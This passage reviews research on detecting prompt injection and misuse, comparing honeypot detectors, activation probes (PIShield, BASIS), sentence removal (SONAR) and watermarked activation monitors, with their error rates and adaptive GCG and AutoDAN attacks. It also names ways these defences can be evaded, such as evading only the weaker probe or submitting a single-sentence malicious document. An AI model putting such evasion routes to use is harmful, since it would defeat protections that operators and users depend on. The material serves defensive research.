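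DataSentinel already has trouble with long documents. In *PIShield*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on clean text from six collections. It flagged at most 1% of the texts in the four short collections but 100% in the two long ones, MuSiQue and NarrativeQA. For detectors that accept only short inputs, they split long texts into segments and raised an alarm if any segment looked contaminated. If they tested DataSentinel this way, the result is direct evidence against splitting long documents; otherwise, it shows that the detector can't handle them whole. Three of the paper's authors also worked on DataSentinel, so the result is unlikely to come from a careless test by rivals.

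PromptLocate, by four of DataSentinel's five authors, also searches for the injected part of a text. It is meant for prompts that a detector has already flagged. A DataFlip injection that passes as clean would never reach it, so it doesn't repair the honeypot. It also depends on a trained detector of its own. When Datta and colleagues used PromptLocate as a defence on BIPIA, it reduced the attack success rate on code tasks from 83.0% to 59.5%, but the rate on emails was 34.5% with it and 32.5% without any defence. They blame the detector's training data, which came largely from a different benchmark.

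### A hardened model as the decoy

Using a decoy that is hard to redirect is the opposite of DataSentinel's approach. When Liu and colleagues used StruQ and SecAlign as both the detection model and the protected model, the honeypot missed at least 95% of the injections, but few of the missed ones worked.

A hardened model usually follows its operator's instruction in both calls, so the detector can miss nearly every attack even though the attacks fail. The model returns the key in the detection call, so the test reports clean data, and it continues with hate detection in the application, so the injection has no effect. Out of 100 attacks, about five with StruQ and four with SecAlign passed the test and worked. The test stopped only one attack with StruQ and five with SecAlign, so the hardening provided nearly all the protection. The injected text competed with a different instruction in each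 call, and in the few successful cases the model followed the decoy instruction but abandoned the target instruction.

A better detector would still have been useful. Performance on hate detection fell by 0.20 with both models, so the added text must have interfered with the task even when the models didn't follow it. Hardening is also unreliable on unfamiliar tasks. On the code tasks in BIPIA, Datta and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 82.0% with SecAlign, almost the same as without a defence. They also found that earlier evaluations often checked only whether a reply began with the injected task's output. When they counted that output anywhere in the reply, plain injections succeeded against SecAlign 38% of the time on AlpacaFarm.

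In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran known-answer detection with six open models that had no special hardening. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector ranks a contaminated input above a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. It also gives each model's resistance to injections under the plainest target instructions, estimated as 1 minus the average predicted chance that an attack succeeds.

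| Model | AUROC of known-answer detection | Resistance, plainest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.500 | 0.420 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.980 | 0.587 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.978 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.500 | 0.206 |

Qin and colleagues explain that resistant models keep the key and easily hijacked ones lose it, so the test measures a model's susceptibility rather than the presence of an injection. This explanation fits the results for StruQ and SecAlign but not those in the second column. Qwen3 32B was the easiest of the six to hijack under plain target instructions, yet the honeypot did no better than chance with it as the decoy. Gemma was the hardest to hijack and made the best decoy. A model's resistance when it translates or summarises is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance when it repeats a key, and a defender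 has to test each candidate decoy with the actual decoy instruction.

### Recognising an instruction without obeying it

A model can recognise an instruction without following it, and its internal activations may show this. PIShield is a detector based on that possibility. It gives the untrusted text to an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B, without a decoy instruction or a key, and the model doesn't write a reply. A linear classifier then labels the text clean or contaminated using the model's hidden state at the last token, which is a list of numbers that summarises the text so far.

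Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated texts. They tried the hidden states from every layer of the model and kept the layer that best separated the two groups on held-out examples. No layer worked well in a version of Llama that was not trained to follow instructions. Like the honeypot, the classifier therefore seems to depend on the model's ability to recognise instructions, but it doesn't need the model to act on them.

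| | DataSentinel | PIShield |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, four short collections | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |
| FPR, two long collections | 1.00 | 0.00–0.02 |
| FNR, six sets built from these collections | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| FNR, TaskTracker attacks | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| FNR, CyberSecEval 2 attacks | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Seconds per input | 0.75 | 0.03 |

PIShield had an average false positive rate of 0.5% and an average false negative rate of 1.4%. DataSentinel missed no attacks in the long texts, but it also flagged the clean ones, so that result isn't evidence that it can detect attacks. The difference in misses is clearest on the two attack collections that other researchers had assembled.

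DataFlip's trick does not obviously work against PIShield, because there is no key to return and the conditional text is itself an instruction. An attacker can still search for text whose hidden state the classifier labels as clean. Zou and colleagues tried this using GCG, with full access to both models and the classifier. They optimized the text both to evade the classifier and to succeed against the protected model, running 100 steps on 100 samples from each of four short-text benchmarks. The FNR was 0.02 on one benchmark and 0.00 on the others. They suggest that the two goals may conflict, since changes that make an injection more effective also make it easier to detect.

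DataSentinel also had low miss rates in nearly all of its developers' own GCG tests, but it failed when Datta and colleagues used a suffix that only had to evade the detector. PIShield's test ran for twice as many steps as those tests but used the same kind of combined loss, so it is weak evidence that PIShield would withstand a better attack. Like the honeypot, PIShield also has difficulty with harmless instructions, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that a document which legitimately contains instructions may set off an alarm.

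### Rejecting only the injections that would work

PIShield looks for an instruction in the data but doesn't predict whether the protected model will follow it. BASIS makes both judgements. It uses attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. A model computes these weights in many parallel units called heads. For each head, BASIS takes the attention from the last token of the input and calculates

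$$\rho = \frac{\text{attention to the instruction}}{\text{attention to the instruction} + \text{attention to the data}}$$

The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the instruction and 0.1 to the data, $\rho$ is 0.75. If an injection reverses those shares, $\rho$ falls to 0.25.

Two linear classifiers, called probes, take these ratios as input before the model starts its reply. The existence probe estimates whether the data contains an injection, and the breach probe estimates whether the model will follow it. BASIS rejects an input only if both estimates exceed their thresholds. On Qwen3 8B, the existence probe relied on about ten heads and the breach probe on 100 to 300, mostly different ones. This suggests that the model uses separate processes to detect an injection and to follow it.

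BASIS rejected 0.0% of clean inputs. Its main advantage is that it also lets through many contaminated inputs that would do no harm. In a sentiment analysis test with Qwen3 8B and the plainest instruction, 322 of 500 attacks failed without any defence. The other detectors rejected at least 88% of these, while BASIS rejected 12.4%. The drawback is that 1.6% of all attacks passed BASIS and worked. With either of the two most protective instructions, all 500 attacks failed and BASIS rejected almost none of them.

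These figures don't count attacks that fail but still spoil the answer. Qin and colleagues count an attack as safe if the model doesn't follow the injected instruction, and assume that the model then completes the target task correctly. The StruQ and SecAlign results give reason to doubt this, since both models did much worse on hate detection even though they ignored nearly all the injections. An operator who wants accurate answers may prefer to reject inputs that contain injections, even if the model would ignore them.

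Qin and colleagues also optimised attacks against each probe, using GCG and AutoDAN, an evolutionary search that produces readable text. The attacker could see the probe scores. They tested one model on one task, with 50 samples for each adaptive attack and 500 ordinary attacks for comparison.

| Probe attacked | Algorithm | Attacks that worked without BASIS | Attacks that passed BASIS and worked |
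|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary attacks | 10% | 0.6% |
| Breach | GCG | 90% | 24% |
| Breach | AutoDAN | 100% | 0% |
| Existence | GCG | 100% | 0% |
| Existence | AutoDAN | 98% | 0% |

Zero successes in 50 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 6%. The GCG attack on the breach probe also shows a drawback of using two probes. An input passes if either score is low, so the attacker needs to evade only the weaker probe. No successful injection aimed at the existence probe got through. A defender who rejected inputs on that probe alone would probably have stopped the GCG attack on the breach probe too, but would also have rejected all the attacks that would have failed anyway.

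BASIS needs the protected model's attention weights, which a company using a closed commercial model can't see. PIShield can run on a separate open model, but then it can't show whether the protected model would follow an injected instruction.

### Removing sentences instead of blocking documents

If a defence blocks a long report because of one malicious sentence, the user loses the whole report. SONAR, the rival defence that Datta and colleagues propose, removes suspicious sentences and passes on the rest. It uses a small model trained for natural language inference, which estimates whether one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. The model outputs only probabilities, so an injection can't make it carry out a task.

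SONAR processes a document in four steps:

1. Split the document into sentences and compare each one with the target instruction. For a sentence $S_i$ and an instruction $I$, one score is the probability that $I$ supports $S_i$ minus the probability that it contradicts $S_i$. The other is the probability that $S_i$ contradicts $I$.
2. Select sentences that conflict with the instruction unusually strongly compared with the rest of the document. A separate check also selects sentences that read like commands.
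3. Extend the selection to neighbouring sentences that also conflict with the instruction or are closely linked in meaning to those already selected.
4. Delete the selected sentences and join the others in their original order.

The third step matters because an injection often takes up several sentences. When Datta and colleagues deleted only the sentences from the second step, context-ignoring attacks on AlpacaFarm succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the complete method. On BIPIA, SONAR reduced the attack success rate from 32.5% to 2.0% for emails and from 83.0% to 15.0% for code, which doesn't divide neatly into sentences.

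An FPR for whole documents is of little use in evaluating SONAR, because it selects at least one sentence even when a document is clean. The researchers instead measured how well five protected models carried out the target task on clean AlpacaFarm inputs. Scores fell by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. The figures for each model average 4.1, though the paper gives 4.3. The real loss may be larger, because these inputs had only 2.2 sentences on average. The measure also deliberately ignores whether the answer is factually correct, so a summary could still score well if it omits an important figure that SONAR deleted.

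For the adaptive test, Datta and colleagues used GCG to add a suffix that made each injected sentence seem to contradict the instruction less. The attack succeeded on at most four of 208 inputs (1.92%). But the suffix targeted only one of the two scores, so the other score and the check for commands could still catch the sentence. Breaking up the injection with harmless-looking sentences also failed. An attack optimised against all the signals at once would be a harder test, and the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated attacks may get through.

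An attacker who controls the entire document may not need optimisation. If SONAR selects every sentence for removal, it keeps the least suspicious one so that the protected model has something to read. Under the published algorithm, a document consisting of one malicious sentence would therefore pass unchanged. The researchers assume that an injection sits inside otherwise harmless text, but the DataFlip tests used inputs with none.

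### A key in the model's activations

The key in a honeypot is random, but the model has to read it, so an instruction in the same prompt can refer to it. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) keep their key out of the prompt. They tested the method as a monitor for misuse, where users try to get harmful answers from a chatbot, not as a defence against prompt injection.

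The provider uses a secret key to generate a random direction in the space of the model's hidden states. It then fine-tunes the model so that its hidden states align with this direction during harmful responses and point away from it during harmless ones. Another term in the loss keeps the model's outputs close to those of the original. To check a response, the monitor measures how closely the hidden states align with the secret direction, averages this over the response, and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

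DataFlip's method would not work here, because the direction never appears as text and an attacker can't tell the model to repeat or avoid it. The attacker can still influence the hidden states through the prompt, but doesn't know which direction to avoid. They can train a substitute monitor with their own key, optimise attacks against it and hope these also evade the real one.

Aremu and colleagues tested this with AutoDAN. They set each monitor to a false positive rate of 1% and measured the share of harmful responses it missed. For comparison, they included Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, which classify text, and ActProbe, which reads hidden states without a secret key.

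| Monitor | Missed, attacks made without a monitor | Missed, attacks optimised on a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| ActProbe | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Activation watermarking | 0.68 | 0.37 |

The contrast with ActProbe supports the idea of a secret direction. Practising on a substitute helped the attacker against ActProbe, because anyone who trains a similar probe finds much the same direction, but it didn't help against the watermark. Optimising at once against four substitutes with different keys gave no advantage either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks evaded all four, and six of those evaded a fifth monitor with an unknown key, about the same share as with one substitute.

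Still, an attacker who ignored the watermark did better, with a miss rate of 0.68 rather than 0.37, and would have no reason to use a substitute. If the attacker chooses the better attack against each monitor, the miss rate is 0.68 for the watermark and 0.88 for the next best monitor, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.37 and 0.79. This comparison is rough because the two columns may count slightly different sets of responses. It is also unclear why practising on the wrong key made attacks worse, since a useless substitute should make no difference.

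The attacker in these tests could not query the real monitor, and Aremu and colleagues make no claims about one who can. This assumption may be reasonable if the monitor is hidden, but a gateway that blocks documents may reveal its verdict. For example, someone who emails an automated assistant can sometimes infer from the reply whether the email got through. Changing the watermark's key also requires more fine-tuning, whereas a honeypot can draw a new key for every document. The fine-tuning slightly weakens the model, which lost up to 2.2 percentage points on seven standard benchmarks.

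Adapting the method to prompt injection would require different training data. The monitor learned from responses labelled harmful or harmless, but a response to an injection can look ordinary. Forwarding an email is harmless if the user asked for it but an attack if the instruction came from the email, so the labels would have to record the source of the instruction the model followed. The monitor also reads hidden states while the model writes its response, so an agent would have to wait for the monitor's result before using any tool.
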